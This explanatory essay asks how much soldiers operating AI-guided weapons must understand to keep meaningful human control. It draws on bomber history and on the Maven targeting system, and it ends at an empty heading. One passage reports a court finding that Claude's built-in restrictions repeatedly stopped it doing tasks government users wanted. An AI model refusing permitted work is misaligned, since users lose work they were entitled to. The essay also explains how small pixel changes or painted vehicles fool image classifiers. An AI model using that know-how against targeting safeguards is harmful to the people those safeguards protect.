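# How much the operators of AI-guided weapons must understand to keep meaningful human control

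## The question, and what the words in it mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, recommend attacks and, in some weapons, carry them out. This software is often trained on large amounts of data, and few people can follow how it reaches a result. Those who can are specialists who design, train, test or maintain the AI, in a company or in the armed forces. The operator is the soldier who activates the weapon, supervises it or acts on its output, and may know little more than which buttons to press. Since 2013, governments, lawyers and campaigners have debated whether humans still control such weapons, mostly under the heading of "meaningful human control". The phrase means human control over the use of force that amounts to more than a person being present or pressing a button, but exactly what it requires is disputed.

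The concern about operators who do not understand their weapons starts from the premise that choosing an attack means choosing what it will do, which requires some idea of what causes those effects. If the operator has no such idea, then the specialists who picked the training data, set the thresholds and judged the test results made the choices that determine who gets hit, perhaps years earlier and far from the fighting. The operator has no grounds for doubting the screen, presses the button when prompted, and so becomes a tool of those specialists. But the specialists cannot make the decision properly either, because they do not know the village, the hour or who is in the street. The operator may know all of that and still be unable to tell how the weapon will respond to it. In that case nobody has all the knowledge the decision needs, and if the attack kills the wrong people, the operator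 can claim not to have understood the weapon, while the specialists can say they were not there.

A writer on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argued in 2018 that human control may be harder to achieve with AI-supported weapons than people in the diplomatic debate assume, and that it may not be enough to ensure moral responsibility for the use of force.

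A common reply is that a bomber pilot could not build a jet engine, yet few people would deny that the pilot controls the bomber. Whether the comparison with operators of AI-guided weapons holds depends on what pilots do know and on what control consists of. A person in control of a weapon must be able to check it, stop it, decide to use it, refuse to use it and answer for what it did. These abilities may require different knowledge.

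### Weapons that attack and software that advises

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey told a UK parliamentary committee that the United States started with a one-line definition like this and that most states now have some version of it.

Such a weapon can be simple. Article 36, a British arms-policy organisation, used the sensor-fused artillery shell as its example in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). A commander picks an area and fires the shell over it. Sensors search the area for an object that fits programmed parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon homes in on the first match. The commander has no further say in what it hits. Tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines, so any of them could fit the parameters.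 A commander who knows how to load and fire the shell but doesn't know this has no particular reason to keep it away from farms and busy roads.

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) quotes an example from a British defence ministry doctrine note of 2011. An unmanned aircraft watches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may authorise an attack. The ministry considered such an attack lawful if the supervisor believed, based on the information available, that it met the requirements of the law of armed conflict. It added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". A decision-support system and a weapon that fires without a person's approval can therefore share most of their technology. Both depend heavily on how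 well the software identifies targets, and a supervisor's honest belief that an attack is lawful is only as reliable as their ability to judge how well the software does this.

Writers on the subject describe the human's position by reference to a "loop", the cycle of finding, selecting and attacking a target. Wood (2026), a philosopher, defines the usual terms:

- A human is *in the loop* when that person has a direct role in the decision. The supervisor who must authorise each strike by the unmanned aircraft is in the loop.
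- A human is *on the loop* when the system carries out attacks without human input but the person can override it throughout. A ship's crew is on the loop when it switches on an automatic defence against incoming missiles, watches it work and can turn it off.
- A system is *off the loop* when nobody can guide or override it after launch, as with the sensor-fused shell.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for an American defence think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had automatic defences. Having a human "on the loop", supervising such a system and able to intervene, may guarantee little control. In the sessions transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate observed that threats from the air can arrive within seconds, too fast for a human to intervene meaningfully.

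### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise but found it hard to reconcile with the doctrine note. In *Killer Robots*, published that April, it called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Wood credits the phrase to Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, though Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, credits it to the organisation.

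Article 36 set requirements for meaningful human control, the most detailed of which concerned information. The operator and others who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there, and why any particular object has been suggested as a target. A human must also start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

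Having a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful human control. Article 36's memorandum of November 2013 imagined someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. No weapon fires unless that person presses the button, but doing so adds no meaningful control. Article 36 (2015) later told British members of parliament that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. That requirement applies equally well to decision-support systems.

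*Killer Robots* also contains an early link between control and understanding. Some existing weapons, such as ship-mounted anti-missile guns and sensor-fused munitions, already attacked based on sensor readings. Article 36 reported the argument that these weapons were lawful because the operator both understood how the sensors worked and controlled where or for how long they ran. By that argument, even a tight limit on place and time is not enough if the operator doesn't understand the sensors.

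*Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that people had soon dropped "over individual attacks" from the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". This left it unclear whether humans were to control attacks, weapon systems or only certain functions of weapons. The difference affects what an operator has to know. Controlling a weapon system might require only a sound idea of how it generally performs, but controlling an attack requires knowing how the weapon will perform against a specific target at a specific time.

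Diplomats took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and later in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). They have changed the wording more than once. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) responded to a draft that used "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". By 2025 the group was using "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and in a working paper, United Nations (2025), several states noted growing convergence on that concept. Wood's explanation is that some states probably found "meaningful human control" too politicised, and Wood regards the newer phrase as a further version of the same idea. "Context-appropriate" allows the kind and degree of control to vary with the circumstances.

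In 2026 the order changed again, to "control and human judgement", for reasons recorded in the UN transcript. Israel's delegate thought that treating "human judgement and control" as a single concept encouraged people to read it as a demand for continuing human control while the weapon runs. The British delegate argued that controls exercised by humans are only one part of the controls a state may need, and that the critical thing is to keep human judgement in applying the law. Canada preferred the older order but could accept the new one. The ICRC said the law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

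The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair listed control and human judgement among the report's requirements when presenting it to the preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate denied that these words set any new legal standard. In November the states parties failed to agree on a mandate for a treaty, as Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The older phrase still appears outside the negotiated texts, such as in the full title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued that same month.

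For judging an operator's knowledge, one deletion matters more than these changes of name. An earlier draft called on states to make the effects of autonomous weapons "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. Under the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should instead ensure that those people can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), asked for the deleted words to be restored and remarked in passing that the exact term for control matters less than its content. The deletion changes the content, because a commander may be able to anticipate what a weapon will do without being able to explain why.

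### How much information is enough

Horowitz and Scharre tried to define the original phrase by looking at how soldiers already use weapons. They rejected the most demanding proposal at the time, from a group of academics who wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and be able to call off any attack quickly. They replied that since at least the catapult, soldiers have fought without perfect awareness and have used projectiles they could not call back after launch.

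Their test case is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about that target comes from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile after launch. From outside this resembles the person with the button and the light. Horowitz and Scharre hold that the pilot is nonetheless in control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge of the missile, the likely targets and the situation, and judges whether this shot is lawful and appropriate. From cases like this they draw three components of meaningful human control:

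1. Operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

Some operators need to understand only part of an attack. A pilot who bombs a pre-planned target may rely on the lawyers, staff officers and commanders who chose it, and each of them answers for their own part, though the authors add that this reliance must not become blind trust. They also count weapons that nobody can recall after launch as controlled, because trained operators clearly understand how these weapons will function in certain environments and what their limits are.

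This is a sensible reading of past practice, but it rests mostly on cases involving missiles, torpedoes and air defences that armed forces had used for years. It also doesn't define "enough information about the weapon". That information could include an error rate from a test range or an account of the features by which the weapon recognises a tank, and these would help an operator in quite different situations.

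### Five kinds of knowledge

It helps to have separate names for five things an operator might know. A room thermostat that switches a boiler on and off can illustrate them all.

| Kind of knowledge | What it is | With a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural knowledge | Knowing which steps to carry out to make the system work | Turn the dial to 20 degrees |
| Behavioural knowledge | Knowing what the system does in which conditions, and how often it errs there | The room takes an hour to warm up, and on most sunny mornings it stays too cold |
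| Working model | A rough causal picture of how the system produces its behaviour, good enough to reason about new situations | The device measures the air next to its own casing and starts the boiler when that air is colder than the setting |
| Engineering knowledge | The detailed knowledge needed to build, repair or retrain the system | Which sensor to fit, how to wire it, how far the temperature may drop before the boiler starts |
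| Case explanation | An account of why the system gave one particular output | The heating stayed off on Tuesday because someone had left a lamp burning beneath the thermostat |

A person can have one of these kinds of understanding and lack another. A tenant of ten years may have excellent behavioural knowledge but no working model, and will do well until somebody moves the thermostat to another wall. A newcomer with a working model can predict that a lamp beneath the thermostat will leave the room cold, without having seen it happen. The engineer who designed the circuit may not know that the morning sun falls on the casing in this particular house. A correct explanation of what went wrong one day can be of little use the next.

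AI makes some of these kinds of knowledge harder to get than others. Wood describes a thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels and uses machine learning to improve, taking clothing and sunshine into account. The owner cannot readily see why it acts as it does. It is close to an opaque system, where people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. When the owner puts on a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. The owner might not be able to get a detailed case explanation, but could have foreseen the trouble from a very crude working model in which the device responds only to the owner's comfort.

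### Three rival answers

On one view, operators control a weapon if they can reliably predict what it will do, and how often it will err, in the conditions where they use it, even if they don't know how it works. Wood defends a version of this view for weapons off the loop, where control comes from limits on place, time and targets set before launch.

A second view is that the operator must understand the weapon, which in the terms above means having at least a working model of it. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots treats users' functional understanding as a key component of meaningful human control.

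Others think it is enough for someone in the chain of people behind the weapon to understand it, even if the operator does not. Philosophers express this idea as the tracing condition. According to *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), the condition is met when at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it has a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

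## What a bomber crew knows about its aircraft

The comparison with a bomber pilot, who has a rough idea of how the aircraft flies, favours the view that operators need only a working understanding of their weapons. The record of bomber crews only partly supports that view, however, and a rough idea may be less useful with a trained network than with an aircraft.

### Two meanings of "analogue understanding"

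The pilot's rough idea sometimes goes by the name of "analogue understanding", which can mean two different things.

Understanding an aircraft can mean having a simple model of it drawn from familiar things. A student pilot may learn that a wing works somewhat like a flat hand held out of a car window. When the front edge of the hand tilts up, the air pushes the hand up. The student can apply this model to new situations, inferring, for instance, that a heavily loaded aircraft must go faster before it will leave the ground. But such models leave things out. The student can't tell from the hand example that a wing tilted too far abruptly loses much of its lift, which pilots call a stall.

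"Analogue" can also describe a machine whose response varies smoothly with its controls. If the pilot pulls the stick back a little, the nose rises a little, and if the pilot pulls harder, it rises more. This smoothness makes behavioural knowledge easy to acquire, because after a few trials the pilot can guess what happens in the cases between them without knowing the cause. The stall is an exception, but aircraft have few such exceptions, and instructors teach students where they occur and how to recover from them.

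The pilot of a simple aircraft usually has both the picture and the feel for the controls. But it is possible to have one without the other, as the crews described below do.

### Who knew what in a precision-bombing crew

No single member of a Second World War bomber crew understood the whole attack. The navigator brought the aircraft to the start of the bombing run, the flight engineer looked after the engines, and the bombardier aimed. On many American bombers the bombardier used the Norden bombsight, a mechanical computer attached to a telescope. It worked roughly as follows:

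1. The bombardier entered the aircraft's height and airspeed, along with figures for how that type of bomb falls.
2. Looking through the telescope, the bombardier turned knobs until the crosshairs stayed on the target. This gave the sight the aircraft's speed over the ground and its sideways drift in the wind.
3. The sight calculated where to release the bomb and, through a link to the autopilot, steered the aircraft there.
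4. At the calculated point it released the bomb automatically.

*Atomic Mission* (Correll, 2010) describes how the crew dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Ninety seconds before release, the pilot, Paul Tibbets, took both hands off the controls and told the bombardier, Thomas Ferebee, "It's all yours." Thirty seconds later Ferebee flipped a switch for automatic release, which left a machine to determine the moment of the attack.

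Ferebee still had a good deal of control over where the bomb would fall. A bombardier could not have built the sight, but knew what information it needed and how the sight used it. If the speed or drift setting was wrong, the crosshairs slid off the target, and the bombardier could correct the setting. An error in the height did not show up this way, so the bombardier had to know to check the height separately.

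Crews also had a standard measure of how far bombs usually missed, the circular error probable, which is the radius of a circle around the aiming point within which half the bombs fall. Correll puts it at about 1,000 feet for ordinary bombing in that war, while Tibbets demanded 200 feet from a height of 30,000 feet. This behavioural knowledge bears directly on the decision to attack. Anyone who knows that half the bombs will land more than 1,000 feet from the aiming point can work out what an attack on a factory will do to the streets around it.

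### What the Hiroshima crew knew about the bomb

The crew knew far less about the bomb than about the aircraft. Correll writes that during training in Utah the men learned only that they would take part in an effort that could end the war. At a briefing on 4 August, William Parsons, a naval officer from the laboratory that had developed the bomb, called it the most destructive weapon ever made. *Defending the Indefensible* (Kuznick, 2008) reports that he added that it would probably destroy almost everything within a three-mile area. He did not use the word "atom". The following night Tibbets told the crew that the bomb had the force of 20,000 tons of TNT.

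Accounts differ on how many of the crew knew they were carrying an atomic bomb. Kuznick writes that only Parsons and Tibbets knew for certain before take-off, and that Tibbets told the others during the flight. Jacob Beser and the navigator, Theodore Van Kirk, later said they had worked it out from the physicists around them. The radar operator, Joe Stiborik, had imagined an improved version of a large conventional bomb. But in an interview 17 years later, which appears in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Atomic Bombers*, the radio operator, Richard Nelson, said the crew had known because they had seen pictures of the test explosion in New Mexico. Nelson may have mixed up what the briefing covered with what everyone learned afterwards. Correll's account suggests this, because in it the tail gunner asks Tibbets in mid-flight whether they are splitting atoms that day, which sounds like someone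 checking a guess.

The crew's knowledge of the bomb's effects matters more to the question of control. A bombardier who knew only that the explosion came from splitting uranium atoms would have had no better idea of what it would do to a city. The co-pilot, Robert Lewis, said in the same set of interviews that the crew had expected the bomb to destroy an army headquarters in the centre. He said, "I did not expect to see the city disappear." Lewis had presumably heard Parsons's estimate two days before the bombing. The figure may have meant little to someone who had never seen such an explosion, or Lewis may later have preferred to remember having expected less. Either way, giving operators a correct number does not guarantee that they can picture the destruction it represents.

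The comparison with TNT was an example of the first kind of analogue understanding, in which people picture something through its likeness to a familiar thing. It gave the crew some idea of the blast, but a figure in tons of TNT leaves out radiation. Relying on that figure alone would therefore not have met Article 36's requirement that those who carry out an attack know the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.

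### The specialist on board

Parsons flew with the Hiroshima crew as "weaponeer", the person in charge of the bomb. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb* describes how he had headed the ordnance work at Los Alamos, turning the physicists' results into a weapon that an aircraft could carry. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he was responsible for arming the bomb in flight and authorising its release. The crew therefore included someone who understood the weapon's engineering and had the authority to withhold it.

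Parsons used his knowledge to arm the bomb in flight, because a crash of the heavily loaded bomber on take-off could have set it off if it were already armed. Correll credits him with deciding to do this after he saw another B-29 crash and its bombs explode on the evening of 4 August. But *Dangers from Accidental Detonations* (Ramsey, 1945), a memo dated 9 July, had already set out the risk, and the committee responsible for the weapon had recommended arming it after take-off. Parsons practised the 11 steps in the bomb bay the day before the flight, and they took 25 minutes in the air.

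Dividing the knowledge in this way created its own danger. Before take-off, the flight engineer, Wyatt Duzenbury, inspected the aircraft and found two containers on the walkway in the bomb bay. They held the tools and explosive charge that Parsons needed to arm the bomb. Duzenbury would have removed them if a film crew's bright lights outside had not distracted him. He knew the aircraft well and was doing his job properly, but the secrecy around the bomb had kept him from learning what the containers held.

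The bomb's designers also relied on engineering knowledge in a way that has no close counterpart in AI. Nobody had exploded a bomb of this type before Hiroshima. The July test in New Mexico used a different design, which squeezed a ball of plutonium with explosives. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another from a gun barrel, and *Invention & Technology* reports that its designers considered this simple enough to need no full test. Specialists who train an AI system mostly have to test it to find out what it does, because they cannot predict its behaviour from its design.

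### The bomber that computers fly

On most aircraft of the 1940s, cables and rods connected the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. The pilots of a B-2, an American stealth bomber, instead send commands to four computers, which move the surfaces. The computers rely on air-pressure readings from 24 sensors in the aircraft's skin to calculate height, airspeed and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

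On 23 February 2008 a B-2 crashed seconds after taking off from Guam for its home base in Missouri. Both pilots ejected and survived. O'Connor and Lloyd (2009), in *The Unknown Known*, a briefing for managers at the American space agency NASA, drew on the Air Force accident board's findings to reconstruct what happened:

1. Moisture had entered three of the 24 sensors. During checks before the flight, a message told the crew that the air-data system needed calibration.
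2. A technician calibrated it according to the manual, and the message disappeared. But the calibration had adjusted the system to suit three wet sensors.
3. As the pilots taxied out, they switched on the sensor heaters, as their checklist required. The heat dried the three sensors, and the earlier adjustment now made the data wrong. The altimeter was off by 136 feet, but no sign beside the runway gave its true height for comparison.
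4. During the take-off run a yellow caution light came on. The pilots saw an airspeed above 100 knots, the point at which a B-2 crew decides whether to continue. The light went out after several seconds and they carried on. The aircraft was moving 12 knots slower than the display showed.
5. Just after lift-off the computers calculated a negative angle of attack, as if the nose were pointing too low, and pitched the aircraft up by 30 degrees. It was too slow and too close to the ground for the pilots to recover.

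Stars and Stripes' *Report faults computer in Guam B-2 crash* compares the calibration to resetting a scale to zero. The technician calibrated the sensors while they were damp, and the heaters then dried them, so their readings were wrong. Having four flight computers didn't help, because all four received the same air data.

Turning on the heaters before calibration would have dried the sensors and probably prevented the crash. Some maintenance crews had done this on Guam since 2006, on the advice of the contractor's engineers. But they passed the technique on by word of mouth, and the technician on duty that day had never heard of it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem*. The board found that "only some pilots and some maintenance technicians knew", according to its summary, quoted in AviationPros' *Air Force* (2008). The technique wasn't in the manual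 either. Hague, a maintenance officer who watched the crash from beside the runway, wrote in *Don't let lessons learned become lessons lost* (2009) that the technician had done everything correctly and that the manual was deficient.

### Which knowledge was missing on Guam

The head of the accident board, Major General Floyd Carpenter, told reporters that neither the pilots nor the technicians had failed and that "it truly was a procedure error". On this reading, the only knowledge missing was of a single procedural step. In response, the Air Force now requires the heaters to be on before any calibration, so a technician who follows orders will avoid this fault without understanding it.

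Nobody had written the step down in two years. The better explanation, from O'Connor and Lloyd, is that people regarded calibration as a harmless adjustment to the altimeter and did not realise that the same data went to the flight computers and could bring the aircraft down. If they had, O'Connor and Lloyd argue, they might well have reported the problem formally. Carpenter said the problem was rare, but rarity cannot be the whole explanation. O'Connor and Lloyd report that maintenance crews on Guam had encountered moisture daily in 2006, and Hague's unit had seen the calibration problem a few times.

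These people lacked a working model. They had behavioural knowledge, since they knew that sensors got wet on Guam and that heat helped. But they did not know how the sensors connected to the rest of the aircraft, so they could not tell that a nuisance was dangerous. It would have been enough to explain that the flight computers use these sensors to work out where the nose is pointing, and that calibration treats whatever the sensors now read as correct. A technician who knew this would have had a reason to ask why three sensors disagreed before calibrating them.

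None of this required engineering knowledge on the flight line. The board later needed that knowledge and had to consult design engineers who had not worked on the B-2 for more than ten years. NASA's *USAF B-2 Mishap* states that only these former engineers truly understood how the systems fitted together. Even so, O'Connor and Lloyd concluded that a complex system should not demand "profound system knowledge in the field". An armed force can meet that standard with good procedures, as long as someone still in the organisation understands the system well enough to see when conditions have changed and the procedures no longer fit.

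It is less clear how a better working model would have helped the two pilots. They might have abandoned the take-off when the caution light came on, but they had only seconds, the light went out, and the display showed a safe speed. Carpenter said they acted as they should have. A working model is most useful when there is time to reason with it, which on Guam was before take-off. The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 had somewhat longer to respond to a sensor fault and still could not save their aircraft.

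### Learning to trust instruments

There is also an argument from aviation that operators need less understanding than this. A pilot in cloud cannot see the horizon, and during a long, steady turn the fluid in the inner ear settles, so the pilot feels level. Pilots therefore practise flying without an outside view until they trust their instruments over their own sense of balance. Joe Chapa, a US Air Force pilot who has published on AI and human oversight at Air University, uses this training as a model for how soldiers can come to trust AI.

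The example favours knowing from practice how an instrument behaves. A student learns to trust the artificial horizon by seeing it proved right over many flights, and does not need to know how to build the gyroscope inside. An untrained person's judgement can also be less reliable than the instrument, so an operator would not gain control by always preferring instinct to the machine.

But pilots have good reasons for this trust that an operator may lack. An artificial horizon measures one physical quantity, and the pilot can check it against other instruments that work differently. If the instrument is wrong, the pilot usually finds out when the aircraft leaves the cloud. Software that labels a vehicle as a tank is classifying the vehicle rather than measuring a physical quantity. The operator may have no independent instrument to check the label against, and may never learn after a strike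 what the vehicle was. Practice without that feedback makes people more comfortable with a system but no better at judging when it errs.

Aircrew's trust in an aircraft also depends on other people. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, they rely on checks before each flight and on the sign-off of the person responsible for preparing the aircraft. The B-2 had passed such checks. Its diagnostics showed no fault after the calibration, and the pilots believed an airspeed display that was wrong. They had followed their training, which relied on the ground crew knowing what their adjustments did.

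### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison holds for engineering knowledge. Ferebee did not need to be able to build a Norden sight, and no account of the Guam crash proposes that B-2 pilots or technicians should be able to design flight computers. Requiring every operator of an AI-guided weapon to understand its training in detail would set a standard that bomber crews have never met. Those crews have needed to know roughly how the machine works and how far to trust it.

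The comparison with a bomber crew fails first because the machines do different parts of the work. The Norden sight calculated a path to a target that a person had found. Ferebee recognised the aiming point, a bridge, from photographs and held the crosshairs on it. A crew that does not understand how a sight calculates a bomb's fall can miss, but it still knows which target it chose. An AI-guided weapon may itself pick out the object to attack, so operators who do not understand how it recognises targets may not know what they have chosen to attack.

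Smoothness is a further difference. A trained network, the type of AI behind most image recognition, multiplies the numbers that make up an image by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. Training sets the weights. Even a very simple version can respond sharply to small changes. Suppose it has one layer, takes in 100,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and gives each a weight of plus or minus 0.01. It reports a tank whenever the total is above zero, and a picture of a lorry scores −5. Now someone who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the total. Each change adds only 0.0001, but together they add

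100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10

and the score rises to +5. The network now reports a tank, though a person would see the same lorry. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the total by only about 0.03.

Real networks are more complicated, but since 2013 researchers have repeatedly changed the networks' outputs with alterations too small for people to notice. An operator therefore cannot assume that a network will treat a case between two familiar ones as it treated those two, though a pilot can assume this kind of consistency for most movements of the stick. The arithmetic also shows why ordinary trials can miss the problem. Chance disturbances such as camera noise seldom combine in the harmful direction, but an enemy has good reason to look for changes that do. An enemy in the field cannot adjust single pixels, but can paint or cover vehicles and watch how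 the weapon responds.

Computer-flown bombers don't always behave as smoothly as the comparison implies, since bad data from three of 24 sensors threw the B-2's nose up by 30 degrees. But investigators took seven weeks to trace that fault to moisture in particular sensors, and one extra step in the procedure dealt with it. When a network mistakes a lorry for a tank, the cause may be spread over many weights, and even its developers may struggle to find it. They can train the network further on pictures of lorries, but this may change its answers to other pictures, so they have to test it again.

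An operator can still have a working model of such a network. For example, the operator might know that the software responds to visual patterns that went with tanks in its training pictures, and may respond to the same patterns on something else. That is enough to make the operator wary around farm machinery, but not to predict which tractors the software will get wrong, or how often. A pilot can learn the speed at which a loaded aircraft stalls because test pilots have measured it. Similarly, an operator needs somebody to have measured the software's errors in conditions like those where it will be used.

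## Who understands an AI-guided weapon, and how well

One company trains the software for an AI-guided weapon, another builds it into a military product, officials test it, a commander decides where to use it, and a soldier acts on what appears on the screen. Each knows something about the software that the others do not, and much of that knowledge never reaches the soldier. No single organisation measures the software's errors and passes the results on to everyone who needs them.

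### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System, the main AI targeting software of the US armed forces, is a useful example because a good deal about it is public. The US defence department, known as the Pentagon, started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main industry partner. A user might work with the system as follows, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank:

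1. Drones, satellites, radars and other sources feed data into the platform. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 sources.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and put a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target.
3. The user picks a target and compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by distance, fuel and time needed. An algorithm can rank them.
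4. The user orders the strike and watches its effects through the same interface.

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran. According to Reuters, Palantir maintains that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, which would make Maven a decision-support system.

The platform also includes a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Users can ask it questions in ordinary language, and it can look for patterns in thousands of image detections or suggest courses of action. Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied the model, Claude. In early 2026 the Pentagon had no second supplier.

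### Where knowledge drops out of the chain

A model's developers have the engineering knowledge, and because they chose the training data and ran the earliest tests, they also know much about where it tends to fail. For Maven, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a government body that analyses satellite pictures, produced image-recognition models, and Anthropic produced Claude. But once Anthropic hands Claude to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see what users ask, alter the model or shut it down, as a judge explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company can only train a new model to replace the old one. The people who know most about Claude's training therefore never see how it performs on a real list of targets.

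Palantir decides what goes into the model and what happens to its answers. It does this through prompts, which are written instructions that set the model's task, and workflows, which link one step to the next. Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported in March 2026 that Maven used several prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software to use another model. A language model can answer quite differently when its instructions change, so Anthropic's own tests of Claude may not show how it behaves for a soldier, who uses it with Palantir's instructions and the military's data.

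The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with human answers and baseline results. The testers therefore learn things about the model's behaviour that its developer may not know, but much of this knowledge is lost if they pass on only an approval or a summary figure. Suppose testers try an image-recognition model on 1,000 pictures of vehicles, 900 from open desert and 100 from towns. It misclassifies 18 of the desert pictures and 20 of the town pictures, so it is about 96 per cent correct overall but only 80 per cent correct in towns. A commander who was given only the overall figure would overestimate how well the model works in a town.

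Unlike anyone earlier in the chain, commanders know the mission and the area, but they may have little say over the software. In March 2026, Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs a Marine Corps project, said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven because the department had issued guidance against it (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). When headquarters replaces a model, what a unit learned about the old model's typical errors may not apply to the new one.

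The operator sees the result of all this as a yellow box or a paragraph of text. An operator who has learned only the interface cannot tell whether a poor answer comes from old data, a badly written prompt or the model. But operators see things that nobody else in the chain sees, such as a yellow box around a school bus. Maven lets users check the labels on images, so they can pass some of this knowledge back up the chain. With Claude, Anthropic depended on the Pentagon to report problems. Such reporting can easily fail, as it did with the B-2's damp sensors on Guam.

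Maven also reduces the number of people between the data and the decision. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell with more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before such software people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data. That was inefficient, but an analyst who has fetched a report by hand is likely to know how old it is and who wrote it. Someone looking at a merged map knows this only if the software displays it.

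### Who sets Maven's limits

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over whether the maker of a model should have a say in how armed forces use it. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for terms allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

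Anthropic based its case partly on knowledge it claimed the Pentagon lacked. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess the Pentagon's operational expertise. The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also argued on moral grounds that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

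The Pentagon held that the government decides how its forces use a lawful tool, and that a supplier must not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the forces would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or secret means of access. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for any exception to the limits. People far from the fighting would then have had to judge a situation they knew very little about.

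The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic. It found that the company could not reach a deployed model, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted. It held that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the competing risks.

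These rulings describe two ways a developer can limit a model, through contract terms and through training. Anthropic could not technically enforce its contract terms or see whether the Pentagon kept to them. Training affects which requests a model refuses, and those refusals persist wherever the model is deployed. A soldier may not be able to tell whether a refusal comes from the training, the integrator's instructions or a fault. The California court described a public health agency where Claude refused some prompts because the agency was using the commercial version instead of the one made for government.

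Both sides argued from a lack of understanding. Anthropic did not trust Claude to carry out attacks unsupervised, and the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to refrain from interfering with Claude. At a hearing in May, two of the appeal judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough for the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A buyer who could inspect a model thoroughly would have less need to trust its maker. A company that knows where its model fails has good reason to warn its customer, who can check the warning by testing, but this knowledge does not determine who may accept the risk.

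### Reasons for keeping the knowledge with a few

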